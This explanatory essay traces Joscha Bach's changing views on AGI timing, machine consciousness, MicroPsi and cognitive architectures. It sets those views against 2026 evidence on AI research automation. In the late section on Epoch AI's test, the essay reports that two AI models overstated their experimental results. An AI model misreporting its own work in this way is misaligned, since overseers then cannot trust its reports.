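# Joscha Bach's changing views on AGI, machine consciousness and AI risk

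## Who is Joscha Bach, and what record of his views is there?

Joscha Bach, born in Weimar in 1973, is a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher. He works on cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind that specify how perception, memory, motivation and reasoning fit together. People outside his field mostly know him from long talks and podcasts. In these, since 2013, he has repeatedly discussed when artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can) will arrive, whether a machine can be conscious, and how dangerous AI is. Large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar systems, reached the public partway through that period, so his statements come from both before and after the largest change in the field during his career.

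### Career

Bach earned a Diplom in computer science, roughly a master's degree, at the Humboldt University of Berlin in 2000, and a doctorate in cognitive science at Osnabrück in 2007. One of his supervisors was the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, whose theory of motivation Bach implemented in software called MicroPsi. Oxford University Press published his book on the subject, *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, in 2009.

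He then moved to the United States. According to a report Harvard published in 2020, his main affiliation from 2014 to 2016 was the MIT Media Lab. According to the same report, Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics let him use its offices from 2014 to 2019 and listed him as a research scientist, but the university never paid him. Biographies often present his Harvard role as an ordinary job.

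His later jobs were in industry. The Foresight Institute's page *Joscha Bach* lists him as vice president of research at AI Foundation, a San Francisco company. By July 2022 he was a principal researcher at Intel Labs, according to Camille Morhardt, who interviewed him for Intel's podcast. The speaker page *Joscha Bach* for a December 2024 hacker congress in Germany lists him at Liquid AI, a start-up that grew out of MIT and builds its own AI models. Public descriptions of his work there give little detail, but a September 2024 profile in Analytics India Magazine gave his role as AI strategist.

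Alongside that job he set up the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, a non-profit that studies whether and how computers could be conscious. He presented it at a Foresight Institute meeting in 2024. Deep Tech Week's *California Institute for Machine Consciousness* lists him as a board director and the person in charge of its vision and direction. The podcaster Jim Rutt introduced him as its founder in *EP 334 Worldviews Joscha Bach*.

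In a January 2020 report for MIT, the law firm Goodwin Procter found that the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had given the university $300,000 in 2013 and 2014 to support Bach's research. The Austrian newspaper Der Standard reported that Liquid AI ended its collaboration with Bach after a US congressional committee published emails between Bach and Epstein in November 2025. Bach told Die Zeit in February 2026 that he had never seen any hint of crimes by Epstein and would have broken off contact if he had.

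### How MicroPsi works

MicroPsi is the one place where Bach had to spell out what he thinks a mind requires in enough detail to run on a computer. The first version, written in Java, dates from 2003 to 2009, and he presented a Python version in 2012. Both build on Dörner's Psi theory, in which all behaviour starts from needs.

A simulated agent in a landscape might have two needs, water and food, each with a set point of 1.0 (the numbers here are only illustrative). The gap between a need's set point and its current level produces an urge, which grows with the gap. If the agent's water level is 0.4 and its food level is 0.7, its urge is 0.6 for water and 0.3 for food.

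To act on an urge, the agent needs a goal, which in this theory is a situation it has learned to associate with satisfying the urge. For water, the goal is a distant well, which the agent has a 0.5 chance of reaching. For food, it is a nearby berry bush, with a chance of 0.9. An urge and a goal together form a motive, and only one motive can steer the agent at a time. The choice depends on both the strength of the urge and the chance of success. If the agent multiplies the two, water scores 0.30 and food 0.27, so it sets off for the well.

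Halfway to the well, the food urge has risen to 0.36, and food now scores 0.32, slightly more than water. An agent that always followed the highest score would turn round, and might walk back and forth between well and bush until it collapsed. MicroPsi avoids this with a selection threshold, a bonus for the motive the agent is already acting on. With a bonus of 0.1, water scores 0.40 and the agent keeps walking. It can still eat any berries it passes on the way.

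To get to the well, the agent first looks for a routine that has worked before. If it has none, it builds a plan from stored units, each made up of a situation, an action and the expected result. If planning fails, it explores or switches to another motive. When it drinks, its thirst is satisfied, and a pleasure signal strengthens the links between thirst, the well and the steps that led there, so that the routine is available next time.

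Besides needs such as food and water, Psi theory includes a social need for acceptance by others and two cognitive needs, for competence and for less uncertainty. An agent that has eaten will still look behind the hill, because not knowing what is there counts as a deficit, just as hunger does.

An emotion is a particular configuration of a few global settings, together with the current level of pleasure or distress and the state of the cognitive urges, so emotion has no module of its own. The settings control how aroused the agent is, how finely it perceives and plans, how often it checks its surroundings and how readily it switches goals.

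The theory is hard to test as psychology because it has many free parameters, its predictions are mostly qualitative, and several of its numbers were chosen for engineering convenience. The emotional part has done best, with researchers adjusting its parameters until the simulated agents performed like people of different personality types on the same task. But the theory is an unusually clear statement of what Bach thought a mind consists of. Motivation comes first, and perception, memory and planning serve it. Language models were developed in nearly the opposite way, by training them to predict text, with no needs in the design. In the abstract for his December 2023 talk *Synthetic Sentience*, Bach asks whether general intelligence requires motivation at all.

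### Computational functionalism

According to Psi theory, there is no "explanatory gap" between conscious experience and a computational model of cognition. Philosophers use this term for the gap between any description of a mechanism and the fact that it feels like something to be that mechanism. Psi theory's claim is based on computational functionalism, the view that a system has a mind because of the computation it performs, whatever it is made of.

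Functionalism holds that a state is a pain or a belief because of its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Similarly, anything that catches mice is a mousetrap, whether it is wood or steel. Computational functionalism adds that the roles that matter for minds are computational, defined by a set of possible states and rules for moving between them. In his December 2018 congress talk, *The Ghost in the Machine*, Bach described things in general this way, as "small state spaces and transition functions". If a brain and a chip passed through the same states by the same rules, a computational functionalist would say they had the same mind.

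Bach also relies on a result from computer science, the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that any universal computer, given enough time and memory, can compute whatever any other can. If what a brain does is computation, then a computer can in principle do it too. The argument depends on that premise, which Bach accepted from the start of the public record. In the 2013 abstract for his first congress talk, *How to Build a Mind*, Bach (2020) called minds "computational machines" and presented the idea as the current form of the old mechanist picture of the world.

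A computational functionalist does not have to think that any existing chatbot is conscious, since the chatbot may be running the wrong computation. On this view, behaving like a person is also not enough to make a machine conscious. A giant table of stored answers could produce the same replies as someone who thinks them through, but it would be performing a very different computation.

The classic objection, from the philosopher John Searle, is that a simulated mind is no more real than a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. Functionalists answer that simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated addition, for example, is an addition, and its result is just as correct. The dispute is therefore over whether consciousness is more like rain or more like arithmetic. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth challenges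 the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. He takes seriously the alternative of biological naturalism, on which consciousness depends on features of living things. Seth and Bach could agree on every technical fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is conscious.

### The dated record

The oldest part of the record comes from the Chaos Communication Congress, which the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, holds every December. The congresses are numbered, so 30C3 is the thirtieth, held in 2013. Bach has written that he kept coming back because he liked the smart, curious listeners and a format free of the usual academic habits. AI Foundation reissued the early talks on its website in autumn 2020. They include *Computational Meta-Psychology* (2020), *Machine Dreams* (2020) and *From Computation to Consciousness* (2020), which is also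 the title of the whole series.

Bach almost certainly did not speak in 2019, at least on the main stages. The CCC's main programme for that year, *Events by track*, lists nothing that looks like a talk of his. He opened the December 2018 talk by calling it the fifth of the series, which matches the talks of 2013, 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2018. AI Foundation's 2020 page for *The Ghost in the Machine* calls the 2018 talk the "sixth and final" part, but the extra number does not come from a 2019 talk. The website's numbering skips from third for the 2015 talk to fifth for the 2016 one, and calling the 2018 talk "final" in November 2020 implies that there was no later talk in 2019.

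He returned in 2023, and again in 2024 with *Self Models of Loving Grace* (2024), which the programme presents as part of the same series. Another talk was scheduled for December 2025, but it was cancelled after the Epstein emails came out, according to the CCC's page for a critics' workshop, *Tech-Transcendentalism as Hypermodern Myth and Neofeudal Ideology* (2025).

The rest of the record is mostly conversation. Lex Fridman has interviewed him three times on his long-form podcast. In 2025 Bach gave a talk at the dAGI Summit, and the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted a summary of it. In early 2026 he gave a newspaper interview and appeared on another podcast, in the episode *EP 334 Worldviews* (2026).

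| Date | Occasion | Title or interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 30C3 | *How to Build a Mind* |
| December 2014 | 31C3 | *From Computation to Consciousness* |
| December 2015 | 32C3 | *Computational Meta-Psychology* |
| December 2016 | 33C3 | *Machine Dreams* |
| December 2018 | 35C3 | *The Ghost in the Machine* |
| June 2020 | Lex Fridman Podcast 101 | *Artificial Consciousness and the Nature of Reality* |
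| 2021 | Lex Fridman Podcast 212 | *Nature of Reality, Dreams, and Consciousness* |
| July 2022 | Intel podcast *What That Means* | Morhardt |
| 2023 | Lex Fridman Podcast 392 | *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness, AI & the Future of Humans* |
| December 2023 | 37C3 | *Synthetic Sentience* |
| 28 December 2024 | 38C3 | *Self Models of Loving Grace* |
| 2025 | dAGI Summit | Talk on machine consciousness |
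| 21 January 2026 | Der Standard | Philip Pramer |
| 26 February 2026 | Jim Rutt Show | *EP 334 Worldviews* |

The table gives the dates on which Bach spoke, except for the newspaper and Rutt interviews, which are listed by publication date. Publication dates can mislead. AI Foundation's pages have dates from 2020, but several of the abstracts on them are years older. Morhardt released a longer cut of her July 2022 interview after ChatGPT had become popular, so a listener could easily take it for a reaction to ChatGPT, although Bach recorded it months before ChatGPT's public release.

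The items also differ in kind. An abstract is short, and Bach had time to choose his words. On a podcast he answers the host's questions at length and on the spot, so a slightly different phrase there is weak evidence that his views have changed.

### What counts as a change of view

In the sections that follow, Bach counts as having changed his view only if he answered the same question differently at two different times. For example, it would count if he gave one date for AGI in an interview and a much earlier date in a later interview, provided he meant the same thing by AGI both times.

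New emphasis or vocabulary does not count as a change of view. In recent years Bach has used the word "cyberanimism" for the idea that the "spirits" of old traditions can be understood as self-organising software running in living things. The word is new, but the claim counts as new only if it contradicts something he said earlier. Earlier silence on a topic does not count either. His 2023 abstract discusses chatbots that work by predicting text and his 2013 abstract does not, but ChatGPT did not exist in 2013.

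It is hard to tell when two questions are the same, since Bach often gives ordinary words his own meanings. In the 2018 talk he defined intelligence as the ability to make models, and distinguished it from being smart, which he defined as the ability to reach one's goals. By that definition, a system could be highly intelligent but bad at getting anything done. In the same talk he first described consciousness as "the experience of what it's like to be a thing", and less than six minutes later as "the contents of our attention". This was clearly not a change of mind, so a similar difference in wording between interviews five years apart may not be one either.

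## When and how has he expected AGI to arrive?

Bach has long expected human-level AI but has avoided giving a date. In the 2013 abstract for his talk *How to Build a Mind*, he called AI at or beyond the human level "very likely", but wrote of its timing, "Nobody knows, because the specs are not fully done yet." He planned to discuss some of the specs he thought researchers already had, including those for motivation, representation, reason and creativity. The date therefore depended on developing a theory of the mind, so faster computers alone would not be enough.

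He gave much the same reason eleven years later, when the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him for the podcast Manifold. Bach said that as a child he thought AGI was obviously coming and would have been very surprised if it had not arrived in his lifetime. He was born in 1973, so that could mean any time up to about the 2050s. Hsu had worried for years that chips would stop improving too early. Bach had not, because he thought even a machine ten times slower than his own mind would be enough if someone worked out how minds function. When Hsu asked about the next decade, Bach said he had never really had a timeline, because he could not predict when people would do something they did not yet know how to do. Hsu recorded the conversation in 2024, though a podcast directory dates the episode 2 January 2025.

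Two remarks from 2023 suggest that he thought AGI might be fairly near. In The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, the host showed him a joke chart of AI opinions on which "AGI soon" meant within five or ten years. The host had put Bach close to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI will probably kill everyone. Bach moved himself between the physicist Michael Nielsen and the pseudonymous commentator Roon, a position that doesn't correspond to a particular year. In the 2023 Fridman interview he spoke of machines that were "about to become smarter than us", which sounds like years rather than decades. But when Fridman asked when things would get weird with AI, Bach gave no year and replied that social media had already made human relationships weird.

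### The route, before ChatGPT

Bach has been much more specific about how AGI might arrive than about when. In the 2020 Fridman interview, he divided AI into three stages. In classical AI, a person works out how to solve a problem, such as playing chess, and programs the solution. In machine learning, a person writes an algorithm that searches for the solution, which is how computers came to master Go. In the third stage, meta-learning, an algorithm would discover the right learning algorithm for the problem. Bach thought the brain was probably a meta-learning system, and he expected research to move in that direction.

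In the same interview, Fridman asked him about transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Bach illustrated their strength with an old program that translated "a bat broke the window" into a German sentence in which a flying mammal broke the window with a baseball bat. A transformer avoids this mistake because its attention mechanism tracks which thing each word refers to. But Bach said that longer texts lost coherence because the model did not yet understand that all its statements had to be about the same universe.

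He also thought that the networks of 2020 were not "sparse" enough. Ideally, he thought, every state a model can get into should match a possible state of the world. As an example, he said that dreams become more boring with age as people learn what cannot happen. Neural networks had so few constraints of this kind, he said, that it was very difficult to get them to imagine things that looked real. Image generators have since made that claim about neural networks look dated, but he continued to demand coherence.

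In the 2021 interview, Bach also described an agent as a controller that generates its own targets. A thermostat is a controller too, but it needs no model of the world, because it only has to reduce the temperature error in the next moment. A controller that has to stay on target over a long time must predict what will happen, and if its task is complex enough, it ends up modelling both itself and the universe around it. In this account, as in MicroPsi but unlike in a language model, the need to regulate something comes before modelling the world.

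### "Ugly and brutalist"

In 2023 Fridman asked Bach whether transformer-based language models would lead to AGI. Bach's main objection was that he found them "quite ugly and brutalist". He compared them to chess programs. The mathematician Claude Shannon had described two ways to play chess, by making a deep plan, as people do, or searching through as many moves as possible. Computers beat people by searching. In Bach's view, language models take a similar brute-force approach to thought, because they train on examples of people thinking and learn to fake it. He added that with enough data the fake becomes indistinguishable from the real thing, and in many circumstances identical to it.

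Bach had seen no proof that language models would necessarily hit a limit that kept them from becoming generally intelligent, though he said he did not know that there was none. He disliked them because they used "way too much compute". A network can learn from 800 million captioned pictures, which he doubted any human nervous system could do. A person learns from a stream of moments in which each resembles the last, discards most of it, and forms a coherent picture of the world from a tiny fraction of the data. He suspected that the more interesting kind of AGI would use somewhat or even massively different algorithms.

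He also addressed an objection from the AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that language models only interpolate between their training examples. Bach asked what would be missing if a model had extracted every relevant dimension from the internet. He said that people learn to reason largely by reading about reasoning, and that even Aristotle got only about 80% of his logic right. He had similarly said in his December 2018 talk that no individual is all that smart, and that it takes an intellectual tradition of several centuries to work out something like a programming language.

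This reply does not fully answer Chollet, because somebody in the tradition had to have each idea first. To get new ideas out of a language model, Bach suggested raising its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, until perhaps 90% of the output was nonsense and 10% was viable. A prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows, would then pick out the viable part. He thought creative people did something similar in their heads.

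### Three limits and how to fix them

Bach saw three clear limits in the language models of 2023. They had no real-time connection to the world, so they could not observe their surroundings as a nervous system does. They did not learn in real time, because developers trained them on large batches of data. They also had trouble staying coherent, for example when writing a long program. He suspected that developers could overcome all three limits without fundamentally new algorithms.

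To supply the missing connection to the world, he proposed combining language models with vision models and with systems coupled to reality in real time. To illustrate his proposal for learning, suppose an assistant is helping someone with a project. During the morning, everything that happens goes into its context window, the text a model can consider at once, which serves as working memory. When the window fills, the assistant moves material into a database and retrieves it when needed. Overnight, the system trains the larger model on the database's contents, perhaps adding new layers. It starts the next morning with an empty database and yesterday's lessons in the network itself. Bach compared this to sleep, and pointed out that people often need a night or two before they can accept that they were wrong about something important.

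He wanted to use the language model as one component of a larger system to make the output more coherent. He said ChatGPT was like an intern he had to micromanage, and that nobody had fully automated the managing yet, although projects such as BabyAGI were early attempts. He expected to see cognitive architectures soon in which every module was a language model or something equivalent. The modules would exchange suitable data structures instead of English, and their interaction would produce the behaviour of the whole system.

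### A master algorithm, or just more scale?

The following year he sounded less attached to modules, although he had spent years designing a cognitive architecture himself. In Latent Space's *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024), he said that a cognitive architecture reduces a mind to a set of boxes, which are probably a starting point at best. He added that a large enough language model could generate much of the complexity when needed. His example was WebSim, a program in which a language model invents a working website for any address the user types.

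He still thought transformers lacked something, telling Latent Space that the transformer is "not its own meta algorithm" and that whoever invented it probably did not have one running in their brain. He wanted to identify the minimal ingredients that would let a system find its own way to intelligence, inventing the transformer when it needed one and then moving beyond it. This idea is close to the meta-learning he had described in 2020.

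Later in 2024, on Manifold, he contrasted this hope with the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI improves predictably with more computing power and data. He said that most of the field had historically looked for a master algorithm that would improve itself once implemented. He still expected AGI to be a different algorithm from the transformer, but still saw no proof that transformers would fall short.

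He also argued that scale might be enough. Researchers had found that vision networks with different designs learn to detect the same features, and a group at MIT had found similarities between such networks and the visual cortex. Bach suggested that any sufficiently general learning method might therefore converge on the same structure, given enough data and compute. In his extreme case, a network trained for long enough on everything a person perceives and does would have to reproduce the causes of that behaviour, and the person would "wake up in it". A transformer might not be intelligent at the lowest level, but it could learn how to be, so he was willing to call it a kind of meta-learning algorithm after all.

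The argument is weakest where it infers the same causes from the same behaviour. A network can match a person on everything in its training data and still behave differently in new situations. Bach presented the idea as a hypothesis. Between 2020 and 2024 he became more open to the possibility that transformers could reach general intelligence. This was not a reversal, because in 2020 Fridman had asked him whether their attention mechanism could lead to consciousness, not general intelligence.

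### How Liquid AI's networks differ

By 2024 Bach worked on strategy for Liquid AI, which builds on the doctoral work of its chief executive, Ramin Hasani. In an ordinary neural network, a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function. A transformer has many layers of such neurons, plus the attention mechanism. Hasani's liquid networks instead use differential equations, which describe how fast something changes. In the original design, the state *x* of a neuron changes at the rate

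dx/dt = −x/τ + f · (A − x)

The first term makes *x* fade towards zero, at a speed set by the constant τ. The second pulls *x* towards a value *A*, and the strength of the pull, *f*, depends on the input and on the neuron's current state. With illustrative values of τ = 1, *A* = 1 and *x* = 0.2, *x* falls at a rate of 0.2 when *f* = 0 and rises at a rate of 3 when *f* = 4. The input therefore controls how quickly the neuron reacts as well as where it settles, and a single neuron can do work that would otherwise take several.

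Bach compared a standard network to a series of dams that pool water at even intervals, and a liquid network to a river that follows the land, splitting and merging. He also said that the technology combined several techniques, so the equation should not be taken as a full description of the company's products.

It is less clear whether he saw this work as a solution to the wastefulness he had complained about. On Manifold he said that liquid networks express more per unit of compute and run on much smaller hardware, which does address the demand for computing power. But he also said that, given the same data and the same training goal, they converge to functionally the same model as other networks. That would not address his deeper complaint, because the system would still learn to think by imitating huge amounts of text.

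On Latent Space, Bach came closer to linking Liquid AI's networks to his alternative to brute force. Asked which qualities mattered most in the company's models, he said he was interested in small, powerful models and wondered how small a model could be and still read and understand a book. He described this as open research that the company had not yet turned into practical applications, and pointed out that he was not a developer of the liquid technology. So he shared the company's interest in efficiency, but he did not present its networks as that alternative when he described them.

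### The 2023 statements against AI in late 2026

Bach's forecast of systems built from many models has held up well. In *Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. People can't closely direct that many agents, so much of the managing must now be automatic. But Bach had imagined modules with different jobs, like the parts of one mind. The number of agents alone does not show that OpenAI's system works that way or that its agents exchange anything other than ordinary text.

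The same result is evidence against weak coherence being a lasting limit, because a long proof fails if any step is wrong, and a computer checked this one. The result also fits Bach's idea of pairing a creative model with a prover, although we can't tell from a check of the finished proof how much the agents relied on a prover during the search.

Bach was at least partly right that existing methods would do much to connect AI to the world in real time. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation about what a phone camera was showing. He had also mentioned motor control, which the demonstration did not test.

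Two of his three remedies for learning arrived within a year. In February 2024 Google announced a version of its Gemini model that could take in a million tokens, or several long novels, at once. The same month, OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT, which keeps facts from earlier chats outside the network, much like his database. The third remedy, overnight retraining, would change the network itself, and there is little evidence about that step. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could match a recent human training method. The models that already knew the method were newer releases. This fits with companies still adding knowledge mainly by training the next version, though it is only one case.

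His complaint about compute still has merit. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 hours, or about a century, of agent time on one problem. That approach worked, but it is brute force by most standards. His claim that nobody had proved a limit on language models also stands, though it was a cautious claim that only such a proof could have refuted. It is too early to judge his expectation that AGI will use a different algorithm.

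In the 2023 interview, Bach also said that AGI would be smart enough to understand how AGI works and to take over building the next generation. This is a more demanding threshold than handling the range of tasks that people can, since most people could not build an AGI either. (The transcript quotes him as saying that it is "not going to be better than people" at AGI research, but the rest of the sentence only makes sense if he meant the opposite.)

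AI had not clearly passed that threshold by late 2026. In Epoch AI's test, models that had not seen the human method spent thousands of dollars on experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and both overstated their results. Newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew the method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

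A November 2026 report by the evaluator METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is more favourable to Bach's expectation. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate closely. The finding is compatible with Epoch AI's, because METR looked at a company where people and AI work together, while Epoch AI left the models to find a method themselves. AI can greatly speed up a research team without being able to replace it, and Bach's threshold requires AI to replace the team.

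## Has he changed his mind about machine consciousness?

Bach thought in 2018 that a machine could be conscious, and he still thought so in 2026. Over that time, he gave several different accounts of what consciousness does. He also at first expected advanced AI to outgrow consciousness, but later wanted people to build conscious machines on purpose.

### A dream made by the brain

In the 2018 congress talk, Bach presented his view as a way to reconcile the materialist position that there is only a physical world with the idealist position that the world is a dream in some higher mind. He said that people do live in a dream, but that the dreamer is the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which belongs to an ordinary physical world. On this view, the same circuits produce dreams at night and the experienced world by day. The self is a character in this dream, and someone who looks in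 a mirror sees the brain's model of their face.

He has repeated this ever since. In the 2021 Fridman interview, he called the person a fiction and said that without it the state of being conscious remains, which he described as "a software state". In 2023, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that consciousness is not a physical object and exists only in patterns of interaction between cells (*Transcript for Joscha Bach*).

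In *EP 334 Worldviews* (2026), Rutt asked Bach about his claim that only a simulation can be conscious. Rutt is chairman emeritus of Bach's institute, so this was a friendly interview. Bach answered that an observer in a laboratory would see only trillions of cells exchanging signals. Those signals let the cells act as one agent, partly by representing what it would be like if there were a single being who saw the world from one viewpoint. In his view, that represented being is the one who has experiences. Bach did not use the phrase "only a simulation can be conscious" in the 2018 talk, but the idea follows from what he said there, because if the one who experiences is a character in the dream, the neurons themselves experience nothing.

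For the same reason, he rejects panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a property of matter itself, as mass is. He told Rutt that physicists can write down what a particle's mass is, but nobody can write down what its consciousness would be. He added that consciousness disappears when he squishes his brain but not when he squishes anything else, and that experience runs at roughly the speed at which neurons communicate, far slower than particles interact. A panpsychist could reply that the brain only organises a consciousness that was already there, but would find it harder to answer the demand for a formal definition.

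### From conductor to consensus

In his early theory of what consciousness does, Bach compared the brain to an orchestra. He presented the theory in his 2016 congress talk and in a 2018 paper, *The Cortical Conductor Theory*. The regions of the cortex are the players, and most of the time each handles its own part. A conductor, which Bach placed in the prefrontal cortex, directs attention, adjusts players that are out of step and keeps a record of what it attended to. Conscious experience is the most recent part of that record. If the conductor stops working, the orchestra keeps playing for a while, which is how Bach explained sleepwalkers who can make dinner without being aware of it.

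In the 2018 talk he said that the record is mainly for learning. Suppose a tennis player wants to improve one stroke. The brain can't sensibly adjust all its connections at once, so it makes one change and stores the situation, the result it expects and when that result should appear. Minutes later, when the player has won or lost, the brain retrieves this entry and keeps or undoes the change. Bach therefore defined consciousness as a memory of what attention contained. He thought it had to be a memory because the brain needs hundreds of milliseconds, and sometimes seconds, to process sensory input, so it can only put a moment together afterwards.

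In 2021 Bach compared consciousness to a small monkey riding an elephant. The elephant is the large system of perception and motivation that moves the person, and the monkey can only prod it. He called consciousness largely "a control model for our own attention". It singles out features and performs conditional operations, and it needs an index memory to do this. Someone looking for their keys, for example, checks the table and then, if the keys aren't there, the coat, which only works if they remember having checked the table. According to Bach, people experience this index memory as their stream of consciousness. This memory is much the same as the conductor's record.

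By 2023 Bach emphasized coherence more. In his account, one part of the mind forms the notion of being an observer that observes itself, and it imposes order on its surroundings until it reaches the boundary of the mind. He thought nervous systems had to discover this process to become trainable. Engineers train artificial networks by sending corrections back through perhaps a hundred layers, which he thought would be unstable in biological neurons. Consciousness would therefore come at the start of mental development, possibly before birth, and would build a model of the world first and a personal self later.

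In the 2026 interview, Bach compared consciousness to the consensus algorithm of a blockchain, in which many computers hold copies of one ledger and have to agree that each coin is in exactly one wallet. Brain regions also have to agree. If hearing places a barking dog on the left and vision places it on the right, the brain has to settle on one dog in one place. Bach thinks consciousness is the process that produces this agreement, and that it includes "second-order perception", which means perceiving that one is perceiving. He suspects that it is almost all-or-nothing, like an engine that stutters and then catches. People would then share the same basic ability and differ only in what they are conscious of.

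These are mostly refinements of one theory. Whether Bach describes consciousness as a conductor or a consensus algorithm, one process oversees the others and makes them fit together. He mixed the descriptions in an earlier interview with Rutt, from around the start of 2023. He first said that consciousness creates one coherent model of the present, and later compared it to a conductor who reflects, coordinates and keeps a record. A reader who published annotated excerpts pointed out that these were two different accounts of its function.

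The annotator was right that the descriptions differ, but they are compatible if the mind needs consciousness to build its structures and can then run them without it. Bach said something close to this in the same interview, when he argued that the United States would carry on for quite some time without a government, but that nobody could have built its roads and schools without one.

The two versions differ more on when consciousness begins. The earlier one places a conductor in the prefrontal cortex, which matures slowly, and this suggests that consciousness develops late and is rather specialised. In the 2023 version, the observer is present before almost everything else. The two versions probably imply different predictions about newborn babies. This looks like a real change in the theory, although Bach does not seem to have contradicted any earlier statement of his about newborns.

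### Cyberanimism

Bach has more recently used the word "cyberanimism" for treating spirits as software, an idea that places this theory within a wider view of nature. His Deep Tech Week biography applies the idea to artificial systems as well as living things. Lifeboat's *Joscha Bach presents "Machine Consciousness and Beyond"*, a summary of his 2025 talk, says that these spirits harvest energy and that consciousness is a simple operator they need to become coherent.

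Bach had most of these ideas before he used the word for them. In 2023 he told Fridman that plants probably have software running on them. He said each cell sends chemical signals to its neighbours and learns how to react to theirs, and together the cells compute behaviour for the whole plant, much more slowly than a nervous system would. He thought this was what our ancestors had meant by the spirit of a plant. In the 2018 talk he had described neurons as "little animals" that fire to be fed, and a god as a background process running in a believer's brain.

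In Bach's cyberanimism, spirits are patterns of organisation, so a rock doesn't have one just because it's made of matter. This distinguishes cyberanimism from panpsychism, although the two can sound alike. Having a spirit in this sense also doesn't make something conscious. In 2026 he was agnostic about whether bacteria were conscious, although he thought they probably weren't. He was much more confident that cats were, because he thought it would be very hard to hardwire their behaviour and much easier for evolution to give them the mechanism that people have.

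### Does advanced AI need consciousness?

Bach's most likely reversal is on whether advanced AI needs to be conscious. After the 2018 talk, an audience member asked what it would take to build a conscious system. Bach said it would need an attention system that keeps a record of what it attends to, and that consciousness would then follow as a side effect. But he expected consciousness in an AI to be "a temporary phenomenon". People stop paying attention to a skill once they have mastered it, and he suspected that an AI far smarter than people would soon find the best way to get at the truth and no longer need our type of consciousness. Psychology Today also reported him saying in 2018 that advanced AIs might have no use for consciousness.

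In 2023, by contrast, he told Fridman that it would be very important to build conscious AI and to "do this as the primary goal". But this answers a different question. In 2018 he was predicting what an AI would need, and in 2023 he was saying what people should build. (One of his reasons was that a conscious AI might be more willing to coexist with people.)

Bach's view on whether machines need consciousness has hardly changed. In the Rutt interview, from around the start of 2023, he thought a machine might never need consciousness like ours because it could get the same results by brute force. Later that year he told Fridman that language models had no causal need to be conscious in the way people are. In 2026 he said that a Waymo self-driving taxi had not needed consciousness either, because its training had already forced its parts to agree.

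One statement from 2023 seems to suggest otherwise. Bach said that nobody can think without consciousness, because by thinking he meant reasoning about one's own mental representations. If that applied to machines, any AI that reasons about its own intermediate steps would have to be conscious. But he was explaining how people develop, and his remark about language models came from the same conversation.

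Even the wish to build conscious machines was not entirely new. In 2018 he said "Oh, certainly!" to the idea of building machines that care about mental states for their own sake, as artists do, but added that this was not what would prevail economically. By 2023 he wanted people to build such machines anyway.

His expectations shifted in one respect. In 2018 he thought consciousness would fade as AI became smarter, but in 2023 he spoke of thinking machines that might be "much more conscious than human beings can be". He said "potentially", so this was a hope more than a forecast. The 2023 remark also fits poorly with his 2026 suggestion that consciousness is almost all-or-nothing, unless he meant that such machines would be conscious of more things.

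### "Nobody home"

Bach has not firmly said whether existing language models are conscious. When Fridman asked in 2023 whether a future GPT could be conscious, he said the answer was not clear even for the models of the time. A model trained on people's descriptions of consciousness can produce a description of an observer that reflects on itself. Bach said one could dismiss this observer as no more conscious than a character in a novel. But he thinks the human observer is also a representation, so he couldn't reject the model's version just for being virtual. He asked how much less causal power it had than the human one.

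A few minutes later he called language models "golems", machines that carry out a task until some condition is met, with "nobody home". He was explaining why he wouldn't start from a language model to build a conscious system. Such a model doesn't know who is talking to whom, and its structure comes from imitating the internet, not from the needs of a being that has to survive. Together, the two remarks suggest that he doubted the models were conscious but didn't think he could rule it out.

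His later statements are similar. According to the Lifeboat summary, he said in 2025 that current models only simulate experience by faking human texts, but that artificial systems might converge on real experience if people trained them on the right structures. He had suggested a similar possibility to Hsu in 2024, saying that a person might "wake up" in a network trained on everything they perceive and do.

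### The institute's hypothesis

In 2023 Bach told Fridman that he would rather start from scratch with something small, perhaps like a cat, that had limited resources and that people could control. He would study how it came to notice its own self-model. The California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC) has turned this idea into a research programme.

Its central claim is the machine consciousness hypothesis. Bach and his colleague Hikari Sorensen have written an essay on it, according to Lifeboat's *Joscha Bach delivers "The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis" at Future Day 2026*. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025), at the institute, states it as the claim that a computing system is conscious because of what it does, whatever it is made of, and that it must be able to perceive its own perceiving. Deep Tech Week's version also describes how consciousness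 would come about. It holds that a general computer with enough resources can implement consciousness through second-order perception that organises itself and makes the whole system more coherent.

CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* proposes to test such ideas by building systems and analysing their internal workings, because behaviour alone is a poor guide to consciousness. One approach uses neural cellular automata, grids of cells that each learn to update themselves based only on their neighbours. Fitz wants to see whether many small learners in a similar self-organising environment will develop a shared model of themselves.

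An experiment could test part of the hypothesis by comparing two such systems, only one of which can monitor its own perception. Bach's account of what consciousness is for would gain support if the self-monitoring system became more coherent or learned faster, and lose support if it did neither. Even after a positive result, a sceptic could still say that neither system felt anything.

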